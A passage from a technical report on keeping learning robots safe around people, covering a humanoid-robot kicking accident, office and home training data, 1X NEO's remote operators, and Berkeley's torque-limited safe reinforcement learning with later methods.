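| Staff let children stand too close | No solid barrier, many children nearby | Distances measured from the video, and the organiser's safety plan |
| The operator steered the robot too close or started the kick at the wrong moment | The parents' statement that staff were controlling the robot | Time-stamped commands from the remote control |
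| The robot followed a fixed routine that could not react to people | The usual design of such shows | The software, and a list of the sensors it used |
| The robot malfunctioned | None | Joint angles compared with the reference motion, and error messages from before the kick |

Poor crowd control is the best-supported explanation, and it would have made the accident possible whatever else went wrong. The case against the operator rests on the parents' complaint, reported in RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). RT is a Russian state broadcaster, but the claim fits how these robots normally work. TechRadar says they usually combine remote control with stored movements, so a person chooses where the robot walks and when it kicks, and the policy performs the kick. An operator's mistake and a fixed routine could therefore both have played a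 part. Most likely both did in Urumqi, where nobody had kept the children back.

On that account, learning played a smaller part in the accident than it first appears. A hand-coded kick would also have hit the boy if it used no sensor that could detect him. The accident is therefore weak evidence that training robots on data without people makes them dangerous. HABIT tests that claim much more directly, because both versions of its robot had the same cameras.

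Learning did help bring such robots to amusement parks, though, because a learned policy keeps the robot balanced and the operator doesn't need to know how. An amusement-park manager, under the pseudonym Huang Nan, told 中国新闻周刊 that anyone who could afford a robot could enter the business and that a complete beginner could easily learn to operate one by remote control. One leading maker's humanoid cost 99,000 yuan in 2025, and some newer models cost less than 10,000.

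Huang's park has four regular operators and puts a safety guard at every performance. Staff move the crowd back before the robots make any large movement, and the robots are not allowed to make big, fast movements while interacting with children. But Huang said the industry has no common standard, so these precautions depend on each business's goodwill. Huang added that nobody has settled on a safe distance or decided whether operators need a licence.

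A rough calculation shows what a safe distance has to cover. Let $L$ be the reach of the robot's leg, $s$ the distance it might drift during the routine, $v$ the speed of an approaching child and $t$ the time between the last moment when someone could cancel the kick and the moment when the foot has passed. The audience then has to stay at least this far away:

$$d = L + s + vt$$

If $t$ is one second and a child runs at 2 metres per second, the last term alone adds 2 metres. Even a quick operator can't reduce $t$ to zero, because a robot stopped halfway through a spinning kick is on one leg and may fall on the person it stopped to avoid. Tape on the ground marks the distance but doesn't reduce $v$, which is a good reason to use solid barriers at children's events.

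The minimum distance in Unitree's instructions would help to assign responsibility. If the boy was standing closer than that, the organiser ignored a warning. If he was farther away, or the instructions give no distance for kicks, Unitree bears more responsibility.

Investigators also need the robot's records, and a business that rents out robots may have no reason to keep them. TVB News reports that Hong Kong lawmaker Wong Kam-fai asked in the legislature whether the government would draw on its rules for small drones and require developers to keep records of their algorithms' decisions. The innovation secretary, Sun Dong, replied that officials first had to work out which areas to regulate. For a kicking robot, a useful record could be quite simple, containing the operator's commands, the joint angles and the robot's position, all timestamped by the same clock.

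## Office and home robots: training in buildings that people use

The robots that kicked children in China had probably learned their routines in simulators without people. The most direct remedy is to train a robot in the building where it will work, while people are using it. Google tried this in its offices, and the American company Physical Intelligence recorded training data in about a hundred homes. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, now sells a humanoid that it hopes to improve with data from its customers' homes.

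Training in real buildings helped robots handle unfamiliar rooms and objects. But the published results from Google and Physical Intelligence don't measure how the robots behaved around people. A robot can spend months in a busy office and still collect almost no examples of interacting with people.

### From simulator to office bins

*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a fleet of Google robots that sorted office waste. Each robot had a mobile base, one arm and a gripper. The waste stations had separate trays for recycling, compost and landfill, and office workers with no link to the project often used the wrong one. The robots had to move misplaced items to the correct tray. They learned to do this through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for moving an item correctly and 0 for anything else.

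An untrained robot would almost never earn that reward by chance, so the team started with a hand-written program that could grasp an object about 20% of the time. They ran it in a simulator and on physical robots to give the learning algorithm some successful attempts to learn from. The team also set 15 tasks of increasing difficulty, from grasping any object to completing a sort. A separate neural network made the simulator's images look more realistic.

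The robots then practised in what the team called robot classrooms, with 20 robots at 20 waste stations. Staff shuffled the rubbish several times a day, and people used images to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. About once a week, the team retrained the policy on all the data collected so far and sent it back to the fleet. Robots running versions of this policy also worked at real waste stations in three office buildings.

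| Stage | Robots and stations | Amount of data | Who supplied the waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Virtual | Half of the training mix | Nobody (computer models of objects) |
| Practice stations | 20 robots, 20 stations | 540,000 episodes in 4 months | Project staff |
| Offices | 23 robots, 30 stations | 32,500 episodes in 14 months | Office workers |

The project took 24 months and gave the robots 9,527 hours of experience. Office episodes made up about 6% of the physical episodes in the table. Half the training mix came from simulation, so office episodes were probably around 3% of the data the policy learned from. The robots could practise all day in the classrooms, but in the offices they had to wait for people to throw things away.

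### What the office data added

Herzog and colleagues did not train a version of the policy without the office episodes, so it is unknown how much those episodes improved it. They did test the effect of physical practice as a whole. A policy trained only in simulation sorted 67% of misplaced objects, and the final policy sorted 84%. Most of the 4,800 evaluation trials behind such comparisons took place in the classrooms, where the team could repeat the same arrangement of waste.

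The offices were probably most useful as a source of realistic problems. The team used the classrooms to recreate the most common office messes, so that robots could practise many times on a situation that had occurred once in an office. A developer could use the same method for encounters with people, by noting how residents get in a robot's way and having trained staff re-enact this in a laboratory.

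Gaps in the simulator also affected the physical robots. In early experiments, it modelled crisp packets as rigid objects that the gripper could hardly pick up. The policy learned to stop trying to pick them up, and it did the same with real packets.

Two tests help separate the effect of a new building from the effect of the people in it. In the first, the team put the same kind of prepared waste in one station in each office building. The robots succeeded 93% of the time there and 92.7% of the time in the classrooms, so moving to a new building made no noticeable difference.

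In the second, the office workers filled the trays. The robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53%, 52% and 39% in three deployments. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 93%, which is a success rate rather than a reduction in weight. But Herzog and colleagues also saw far more varied waste in the offices, including overflowing trays, spilled liquids and packaging too big for the gripper, so people made the robots' job harder even without going near them.

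The 39% comes from the summer of 2022, when more workers were back in the offices after the pandemic, and covers 277 visits to waste stations. The 53% covers only 15 visits in 165 days, so it is much weaker evidence. An office that quiet is also closer to an isolated training environment than to a normal workplace.

### When somebody came to the bin

Herzog and colleagues report no results on how the robots behaved around people, such as counts of encounters, collisions or near misses. They describe the visits to waste stations as autonomous but don't say who supervised the robots in the offices.

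They do describe safeguards that would have given a bystander some protection. Software kept the gripper in a box-shaped space above the trays and the base in a rectangle in front of them. Depth sensors built a map of the robot's surroundings, and the controller cut a movement short if any part of the robot except its fingers would hit something on the map. The robot also stopped if the force at its wrist exceeded 7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram object.

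These safeguards would probably work well for someone standing still. A moving hand is harder to avoid, because the policy chose only one movement per second and a hand can easily travel a metre in that time. The safeguards also didn't teach the policy to yield to people. A successful sort earned the same reward whether the robot stopped short of a worker's hand or brushed against it on the way. Waiting for someone to throw away a cup would have slightly reduced the policy's expected reward, because later rewards counted for less.

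Separate software drove the robot to a waste station, and the learned policy took over only once the robot arrived. Any encounters with people in the corridors therefore did not help train the policy.

The researchers mention no injuries in the robots' 3,803 station visits, but this is limited evidence that the robots are safe around people. Even if nobody was hurt, the rule of three applies only to visits during which somebody came within reach, and the number of those is unknown. If they were one visit in 20, or about 190 in total, the true rate of injury could still be as high as 1.6% per encounter.

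### AutoRT's rule against tasks involving people

In a later Google project, robots looked for their own tasks in occupied offices. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how 53 robots gathered about 77,000 episodes in four office buildings over seven months. People and robots could both move freely around the buildings.

A robot drove to a place with objects in it. One model described the camera image in words, and a large language model then suggested tasks, such as picking up a sponge. A second step checked each task against written rules and either rejected it or assigned it to a simple picking program, a learned policy called RT-2 or a human operator.

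The researchers called their rules a Robot Constitution. The first rule, adapted from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, forbids a robot to injure a human being. Another is that the robot "shall not attempt tasks involving humans, animals or living things". Under this rule, a robot may pick up a cup from a desk but may not hand it to someone or take one from them.

The rule was sensible for robots that failed most of the time. The picking program succeeded in 21% of its episodes and RT-2 in 4.7%. Ahn and colleagues attribute RT-2's low rate largely to the difference between these offices and its training data. But the rule also kept almost all direct interaction with people out of the new data, so the choice of tasks isolated the robots from people even though they shared a building.

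The rule could not keep bystanders away once a task had begun, because the language model only checked the task beforehand and did not control the arm. If somebody reached for the same orange as the robot, the task now involved a human, but the model did not check it again. The person then relied on a force limit in the robot's joints and on a supervisor with an emergency stop. One supervisor watched three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones, and had to keep them all in sight unless the workspace was barricaded, so a robot could be working behind a barrier even in an occupied building.

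The number of useful examples of yielding in such a dataset is roughly

$$E = N \times f \times y$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes, $f$ is the fraction in which a person enters the robot's path, and $y$ is the fraction of those in which the robot pauses or draws back. A large $N$ is little help if $f$ or $y$ is close to zero.

The picking program produced 95% of AutoRT's episodes. It was written only to pick up objects, so its $y$ was probably close to zero however often people got in the way. Human operators could decide to yield, but they controlled only 3,060 episodes. If a person got in the way in 2% of those and the operator always yielded, the dataset would contain about 61 examples of yielding, spread over many different tasks. By comparison, HABIT has around 200 recordings with people present for each of its test tasks.

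The 2% is only an illustration, because Ahn and colleagues do not say how many episodes had people nearby. People were probably in view at times, since one of the suggested tasks was to move a tripod "further from the person".

To test how well the rules filtered out bad suggestions, the researchers set up five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, including people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. The share of suggested tasks that were safe and feasible rose from 18% without the rules to 83% with the rules in both the suggestion and checking steps. In ordinary scenes, the check caught 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks. The 14 it missed were all meant for human operators, who refused to do them.

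These results support using written rules as a first filter, but they also show why someone still had to supervise. They cover only the choice of task, not how an arm moves when a person leans in front of it. The tests of whether the new data was useful for training also involved only objects. After training on that data, an older policy went from 0 to 3 successes in 24 attempts at picking things up from unfamiliar heights, and from 1 to 3 in 10 attempts at wiping.

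### A hundred homes, but which residents?

Homes vary more than offices do. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) set out to build a robot that could work in a home it had never seen. They collected about 400 hours of data from mobile two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes, then added recordings from stationary arms in other homes, laboratory data and material from the web. These additional sources made up 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training.

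The finished model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in three real homes that were not in its training data. The researchers used mock rooms for more controlled comparisons. They trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well in the mock rooms as a version trained in those rooms.

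This is good evidence that variety can prepare a robot for an unfamiliar kitchen. Training among enough different households might also prepare it for unfamiliar people, but Black and colleagues did not test that. They do not say whether residents were at home during the recordings or the tests.

The scoring covers only how the robot handles objects. In the dishes task, the robot gets one point for each of four items it picks up and another for each one it puts in the sink. A robot that bumped into a resident on the way could still score 8 out of 8. The control system has no separate collision detection, unlike the control system on Google's waste-sorting robots, so how the robot moves around a person depends almost entirely on what the model has learned.

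One training step could have removed examples of good behaviour. For the second phase, the researchers kept only successful robot episodes below a fixed length. When an operator stops to let a resident pass, the episode gets longer, so the filter is more likely to discard it. Nobody has reported whether the recordings contained such pauses. A developer who wants a robot to learn to wait for people would need to exempt these pauses from the limit.

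Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.5* (2025) describes the model's policies as reactive and includes videos of people interfering with the robot, but it does not give the number of trials or the rate of contact. The videos are weaker evidence than the HABIT trials, in which π0.5 learned to retreat from people after retraining on data that included people.

Physical Intelligence's later paper *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that can use new kitchen appliances and fold laundry with a new robot, without any recordings of that robot folding laundry. Such skills will make robots more useful in homes, so residents will be near robots more often.

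### NEO and its remote operators

1X's humanoid, NEO, costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported that NEO should reach American homes in late 2026, with human operators controlling it at first. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described it as already on sale but still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

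Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried 1X's home robot, NEO, before its launch in October 2025. According to DroneXL (2025), the robot could not do any task without remote control. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told Stern that early buyers must accept operators seeing inside their homes because 1X can't improve NEO without customers' data.

NEO's owner schedules sessions in which an operator does the chores that the robot can't do alone, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The recordings can then help train the robot. Artificial Corner's *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop* identifies the operators as 1X employees in the United States. Before the launch, 1X had trained NEO's own model on data from offices and employees' homes, according to *NEO Home Robot*, a profile by the consultancy ChoZan. Employees are a reasonable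 group to start with because they know the robot's faults, but that knowledge may also make them behave differently from customers.

1X limits the harm that a mistake could do. Road to VR reports that NEO may not pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy, a rule that helps protect residents whichever policy or operator is in control. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes how NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but adds that such hardware still needs reliable autonomy. None of these accounts reports how often NEO touches a resident or yields to one.

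1X has made more detailed promises about privacy. Owners can mark areas that NEO may not enter, and the company can blur people in the images. 1X says in its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, that it uses data from real tasks to improve NEO's abilities and safety. It promises not to sell the data or build profiles of customers, and it lets them opt out.

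remio's *Inside the 1X NEO Robot* describes the arrangement differently, with 1X asking for consent before it uses data for training. The FAQ is the better source because it is the company's own text. The difference is important because many people never change a default setting, and under an opt-out their homes would become training data without any active decision. remio also reports that operators can't take control without the owner's approval.

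Critics object to the operator as much as to the recordings. *The NEO Robot*, a blog post, compares 1X's plan with Tesla's use of data from its cars, but argues that NEO lets a stranger look into people's most private spaces. The Robot Report describes having remote workers do housework or help in care homes as a more realistic business for 1X than full autonomy. It also says 1X should make clear when a person is in control and protect the data with strong safeguards.

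### Learning from residents without endangering them

The best argument for recording in customers' homes is that the people who live there are missing from laboratories. HABIT's trained staff can't stand in for a toddler, someone with a walking frame or a teenager who enjoys teasing the robot. Customers will also meet the robot whether or not anyone records their encounters, and if the company learns nothing from them, the robot may keep making the same mistakes for longer.

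However, the first households take a risk that mostly benefits later customers. A buyer can agree to that, but a visiting friend has probably never seen the terms, and a small child can't understand them. The recordings also show medicines, arguments and people half dressed. Paid adult volunteers in a mock apartment could supply some of the missing data, with proper consent and a supervisor in the room. A company should therefore have a good reason for each kind of encounter it leaves for customers' homes.

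Remote operation reduces the physical part of this risk because a person, rather than an unfinished policy, chooses the movements. But NEO's operator depends on the robot's cameras and an internet connection, while AutoRT's supervisors had the robots in sight and could press an emergency stop. If the video delay, the operator's reaction and the return signal together take half a second, a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 50 cm before the robot responds.

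Some privacy measures have little effect on the robot's performance, as was the case with face blurring in HABIT. Blurring whole bodies would do more harm because it would hide the arms and posture that show the robot what a person is doing. It could also make it harder for an operator to see that somebody is about to reach.

An owner who dislikes being watched may book the operator for a time when everyone is out. That is the safest and most private choice, but it produces data with no people in it. Unless 1X records whether anyone was in the room, it could collect thousands of hours in family homes and greatly overestimate how much the robot learned about families.

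Opting out can distort the data too. Suppose 20% of customers have small children, and half of them refuse to share recordings, compared with 10% of everyone else. The share of homes with small children in the training data is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.12$$

so they fall from 20% of customers to 12% of the data. Engineers can partly correct this by giving those recordings more weight. But reweighting assumes that the families who refuse are like those who agree, and the most cautious parents may well run their homes differently. The correction also shouldn't become a reason to press families into sharing. Paid sessions with volunteer families, who know exactly what the robot records, would be a fairer way to fill the gap.

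The hardest step comes when the learned policy takes over from the operator. To prepare, a company could run the policy in the background during remote sessions while the operator keeps control. Software would log every moment when the policy would have moved towards a person but the operator held back. This log could reveal many dangerous mistakes before residents were exposed to them, though the cameras would still record the residents. However, people would be reacting only to the operator's movements, so the company would not learn how they react to the policy's movements until the policy was in control.

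## The Berkeley experiment: low force first in a new setting

When a learned policy first takes over from an operator, its mistakes can hurt someone. In 2017, Held and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested their proposal to start a robot at low force in any new setting. They raised the limit on motor force only as the robot's safety record allowed.

The Berkeley experiment used a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms. The robot had to swirl a cup in a horizontal circle without spilling the contents. The policy learned the task in a simulator and then adapted to a different simulated robot or to the physical one. With the force limits, the physical robot spilled fewer than half as many almonds as without them. But no person took part, and the worst-case guarantee for the start of learning did not hold on the physical robot.

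### From damage to torque

Held and colleagues penalised unsafe behaviour in the reward, but they point out that such penalties are only expected to produce a safe policy at the end of training, and a physical robot can break something long before then. They wanted to keep the expected damage under a limit in every round of learning.

Their argument starts with a safety rule that the designer chooses. For the cup, the rule is a maximum tilt, beyond which the contents may spill. The unsafety rate $p$ is the fraction of time steps in which the robot breaks the rule. If damage $d$ can happen only in those time steps, then

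$$\mathbb{E}[d] = p\,\mathbb{E}[d \mid \text{unsafe}] \le p\,d_{\max}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the worst damage the robot can do when it breaks the rule. Held and colleagues assume that this is proportional to the torque limit $T$, the greatest turning force that the software lets any joint apply. When the policy outputs a higher torque, the software replaces it with $T$. With damage measured in units that make the constant of proportionality 1, the expected damage stays within a chosen limit $D$ as long as

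$$p \times T \le D$$

Torque is measured in newton-metres (N·m). A 100-gram weight at the end of a one-metre rod has a turning effect of roughly 1 N·m. If $D$ is 0.5, a robot that is unsafe half the time may use up to 1 N·m, and one that is unsafe a tenth of the time may use up to 5 N·m.

The researchers did not measure how damage grows with torque, and they note that other formulas would work equally well in their method. But the choice of formula affects how much safer a robot must become before it can use more torque. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017), from a related Berkeley project, penalized collisions in proportion to the square of the robot's speed. If damage grew with the square of torque, the constraint would be $pT^2 \le D$, and a robot would have to cut its unsafety rate to a quarter before it could double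 its torque limit.

An average also doesn't show how severe the worst accident is. In the product $p \times T$, ten light knocks count the same as one knock that does ten times the damage. That is reasonable for spilled almonds, but ten bruises are not equivalent to one broken bone. Near people, a designer would also need to limit the harm from any single event.

### Predicting the next round

In each round of learning, the robot runs several episodes, the algorithm updates the policy, and the software counts the unsafe time steps to get $p$. But that count comes from the old policy under the old torque limit, and both will be different in the next round. Held and colleagues therefore add two allowances to $p$ before setting the next limit.

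The first allowance covers a higher torque limit. The policy doesn't output one fixed torque for each situation but draws it at random from a bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Raising the limit affects only the draws that the old limit would have cut. The researchers assume that every one of those could now be unsafe:

$$\Delta p_1 = \text{average over visited states of } P(|\text{torque}| \ge T)$$

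For a curve centred on zero, $\Delta p_1$ is about 0.05 when the limit is twice the standard deviation. This is cautious, because a torque barely above the old limit will rarely turn a safe movement into an unsafe one. The allowance does not depend on how far the limit rises.

The second allowance covers the policy update. The learning algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, restricts how much the policy can change in one round. It measures the change by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and keeps the average below a number $\delta$. For two bell curves of equal width, a divergence of $\delta$ means that their centres are $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart. The curves cross halfway between the centres, so the area they share is

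$$A = 2\Phi\left(-\sqrt{\delta/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The rest of the new curve, $\Delta p_2 = 1 - A$, consists of behaviour that the old policy was less likely to produce. Held and colleagues assume that all of it could be unsafe. They then set

$$p' = p + \Delta p_1 + \Delta p_2, \qquad T = \frac{D}{p'}$$

The expected damage is $D$ if the unsafety rate rises by the full amount allowed for, and lower if it rises by less.

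In a less cautious approximation, the researchers calculate both allowances by averaging over the states that the robot visited in the previous round. But a new torque can move the arm somewhere it has never been, where even familiar actions are unsafe. They try to keep this error small by letting the torque limit rise by no more than 5% per round.

### A worked example

Suppose $D$ is 0.5 and the robot was unsafe in 10% of time steps in the last round. Another 5% of its torques reached the limit, so $\Delta p_1$ is 0.05. During adaptation, Held and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.05, which gives

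$$\Delta p_2 = 1 - 2\Phi(-0.158) \approx 0.126$$

The predicted unsafety rate is then $0.10 + 0.05 + 0.126 = 0.276$, and the torque limit is $0.5 / 0.276$, or about 1.8 N·m. If neither increase happens, the expected damage is only $0.10 \times 1.8 = 0.18$, about a third of what the designer would tolerate.

The robot can't jump to that limit, however. In the simulated tests it starts at 0.1 N·m, and at 5% per round it needs

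$$\frac{\ln(1.8/0.1)}{\ln 1.05} \approx 59.2$$

or 60 rounds to reach 1.8. Each round has five episodes of 200 time steps, and each time step lasts 50 milliseconds, so a round takes 50 seconds of movement. Sixty rounds take 50 minutes, plus the time needed to reset the robot. That is a modest price for a gentle start.

The allowance for policy updates also limits how much torque the robot can use. Even with no unsafe time steps and no torques at the limit, the robot could not go above $0.5/0.126$, or about 4 N·m, while it continued to learn at this rate. Smaller updates would allow more torque but slow the learning, so a designer has to trade learning speed against how soon the robot may use more torque. With $\delta$ at 0.01, the value used in the original training, $\Delta p_2$ falls to 0.056 and the limit in the example rises to about 2.4 N·m.

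### Tests in simulation

Held and colleagues imitated a move to an unfamiliar setting by training the policy on one simulated PR2 and testing it on another whose masses and damping were 10 to 100 times smaller. Movements that suited the original arm could easily be too violent for the lighter one. They ran each version of the method five times with different random seeds.

The adaptive limit kept the expected damage below 0.5, whereas a fixed limit of 3 N·m led to much higher damage, especially in the early rounds. The researchers then tested three other versions: one without the allowance for the torque limit, one without the allowance for the policy update, and one without either. All three exceeded the damage limit, so both allowances were needed even though each is based on a very pessimistic assumption.

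But the graphs show $p \times T$, the quantity that the method controls, rather than damage itself. A low torque limit reduces that product by definition. A fixed limit of 0.5 N·m would also have satisfied the constraint, whatever the policy did, because $p$ can't exceed 1. Adapting the limit lets a robot with a good record use more torque and finish its task faster. A comparison with a low fixed limit would have shown how much this helps, but the researchers compared their method only with the high one.

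They also tried four values of $D$, and in some runs the measured damage went over the limit. They attribute this to random variation in small batches. With larger batches, the method stayed within the limit in every experiment.

A rough calculation shows how much an average over five episodes can vary by chance. It assumes that the true unsafety rate stays the same from round to round and that the unsafe share of individual episodes has a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard deviation is then 0.09 for the average over five episodes and 0.13 for the difference between two successive averages. In the worked example, the two allowances together add 0.176, so chance alone would push the measured damage over the limit in about 8% of rounds. With 50 episodes per round this would almost never happen, but sixty rounds would take more than eight hours instead of 50 minutes.

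Some of these overshoots may be measurement noise rather than real increases in danger. But the same noise can make a dangerous robot look safe for a round. The 5% rule helps because one lucky batch can't raise the torque limit very far.

### Almonds on the floor

The physical PR2 had much more friction than the simulated one, so its arm would not have moved at 0.1 N·m. Held and colleagues therefore started it at 1.8 N·m, raised $D$ to 1.3 and increased the policy's torques by 30%. They also halved the variance of its random torques to avoid unsafe movements.

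| | Simulated PR2 | Physical PR2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting torque limit | 0.1 N·m | 1.8 N·m |
| Damage limit $D$ | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Expected damage at the start if every time step is unsafe | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Runs measuring expected damage | 5 | 3 |

All three runs on the physical robot stayed below the damage limit. The researchers then filled the cup with almonds and counted how many fell out in 10,000 time steps (a little over eight minutes). Over five repeats, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with their method and 18.2 without torque limits, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). This is the best evidence in the paper because spilled almonds are real damage that doesn't depend on the formula.

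The adaptive rule's contribution is less clear. The robot may have spilled fewer almonds simply because its torque limit stayed low throughout. Ten thousand time steps make only ten rounds, in which the limit could have risen from 1.8 to no more than about 2.8 N·m. A third group with a fixed limit of 1.8 N·m would have shown whether adapting the limit made a difference.

The table also shows a gap in the safety argument. The method requires the starting torque limit to be below $D$, so that the expected damage is acceptable even if the policy is unsafe in every time step. This is the most valuable part of the argument on the first day, because it is the only part that needs no data from the new setting. The starting limit was well below $D$ in simulation, but on the physical robot it was 1.8 and $D$ was 1.3. The constraint could therefore hold at the start only if the robot was unsafe in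 less than 72% of time steps. The robot evidently met this condition, but nobody could have known that it would before switching it on.

Friction absorbed part of the 1.8 N·m, so less than that was available to push against an obstacle. If the worst damage depends on the torque left over after friction, the starting guarantee may have held after all. But the researchers kept the simple proportional formula and did not make that argument. Raising $D$ above 1.8 would have restored the guarantee on paper, but only by tolerating more damage. Any real robot needs some minimum torque to move, and a designer can't assume that this minimum is harmless.

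### When a weak robot is more dangerous

The approach assumes that less torque means less damage. This holds for the PR2, because springs carry the weight of its arms and keep them from falling when the motors are weak, but not for a robot that has to hold something up. A one-kilogram jug held half a metre from the shoulder requires about 4.9 N·m at that joint, more than the 3 N·m maximum in the simulated tests. A home robot that began at 0.1 N·m would drop the jug, and one helping somebody out of a chair could drop the person.

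Balancing robots are an even clearer exception. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, point out that cutting the power to a walking humanoid causes an uncontrolled fall, so it is safe only while its motors keep it upright. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that an emergency stop must start a controller that preserves the robot's balance. As the torque limit of such a robot rises, the worst damage it can do first decreases, because it becomes able to stand, and then increases once it can hit hard. Held and colleagues used the same limit for every joint, but a humanoid would at least need a higher limit for its legs than for its arms. Even that might not work if it swings its arms to keep its balance.

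Low torque can also prevent learning. *Learning to Get Up* (2022) reports that simulated humanoids with low torque limits may never discover how to stand. The researchers got better results by starting with high limits and gradually lowering them, the opposite of the Berkeley schedule. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) also found that simulated walkers fail below a certain torque. In *SATA*, however, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gradually raised the torque limits of a simulated four-legged robot and report that this made early learning easier. The limits rose on a fixed schedule, regardless of how safely the robot behaved.

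These results conflict less with the Berkeley method than they seem to. A robot can learn at full strength in a simulator, where a fall does no damage, then start with low force in the real world. Held and colleagues partly did this. They varied the torque limit during the original training and gave the policy the current limit as an input, so the robot had already practised moving at different strengths. They report that this helped it adapt quickly.

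### Counting unsafe moments near a person

The method could in principle protect people if the designer replaced the rule about the cup's tilt with one about distance, so that $p$ measured how often the robot came too close to somebody. But the software can only estimate $p$ by counting the times this happens. In the worked example, 10% of time steps are unsafe. If that rate held for all sixty rounds, the robot would spend about five minutes in total too close to the person.

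Whether this is acceptable depends on how the designer defines "too close". With a wide margin, most violations would be harmless near misses, but they would be frequent, so the torque limit would stay low and the robot might be too weak to do its job. With a narrow margin, the robot could use more torque, but many violations would be actual contact. Data from elsewhere would help, but *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a shortage of detailed recordings of failures and near misses involving contact.

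The two allowances cover a stronger robot and a changed policy, but not a person who gets used to the robot and reaches across its path more often. Covering this change would require a third allowance, $\Delta p_3$. If it were 0.1, the torque limit in the worked example would fall from 1.8 to about 1.3 N·m. The other two allowances come from the known shape of the policy's bell curve, but there is no such formula for a person's habits, so an engineer would have to estimate $\Delta p_3$ from long observation or guess.

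A more immediate danger arises if the robot adapts in an empty room. As its unsafety rate falls, the software raises the torque limit, so the robot is at its strongest when the first visitor walks in. The software recalculates the limit only at the end of each round, so the visitor could face the full torque for up to 50 seconds. A person's arrival makes the setting new for this robot, and the torque limit should drop at that moment. That would require a sensor that reliably detects people, which the cup experiment did not need.

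### What replaced the torque rule

David Held was also a co-author of a more general method published in the same year. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wrote that the assumptions behind the torque rule "restrict the applicability" of the earlier approach. They kept the demand for safety in every round but dropped the torque limit. Instead, each unsafe event has a cost, and the algorithm looks for the best policy update whose predicted total cost $J_C$ stays below a limit $d$. They also proved a bound on how far an update could overshoot:

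$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any one state. The bound accounts for the new policy visiting different states, which the torque rule only approximated.

However, the bound can be very loose. With the Berkeley settings of $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the last term is about $120\epsilon$. If every unsafe time step counts as 1, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about one-sixth. Achiam and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking robots. It also no longer limits how hard the robot can hit when the prediction is wrong.

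Other researchers made caution depend on the situation. The small drone and model car in the project by Kahn and colleagues slowed down where their collision predictor was uncertain and sped up where it was confident. In principle this solves the problem of the unexpected visitor, because the robot should slow down as soon as it sees something unfamiliar instead of after a full round. But the robots still had to collide with things at low speed to learn what a collision looks like. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), Zhang, Cheung and colleagues moved those early accidents into practice environments where they did no harm. Their simulated robots learned there to predict catastrophes and then avoided risky actions in the new setting.

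Another replacement for low torque is a cautious backup policy. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let a robot explore until its safety penalties so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of those to come, reach a set limit, at which point the backup policy takes over. They prove that, with high probability, the robot stays within that limit in every episode, and they tested the method on physical hardware. The proof requires a model with reliable estimates of its own uncertainty and a backup policy that is already safe in the new setting, but a robot trained alone has no policy that is safe around people.

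Two recent methods try to avoid dangerous learning in the real world. *SPiDR* (2025) trains a policy entirely in simulation so that it meets its safety limits from its first real run, and reports success on two physical robots. *SafeDojo* (2026) improves VLAs inside a learned video model, which predicts what the cameras would see and how likely each movement is to cause contact. On a physical Franka arm, it had the best average rate of safe success over five tasks. Neither method needs to count real accidents, but their risk estimates can be no more accurate than the simulator or video model that produces them.

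Engineers still use fixed physical limits alongside the newer algorithms. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, learned policies for contact tasks now mostly output target positions, forces or stiffness settings, and a separate controller turns these into torques. An engineer can therefore limit force in the controller instead of the policy. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this in *SERL*, using a robot arm whose controller acts like a spring between the hand and its target. They capped the distance between the two, which limits the spring's force. The policy could still command large movements through empty space. It learned to insert a circuit-board component in about 20 minutes of practice on the real robot, then succeeded in all 100 test trials.

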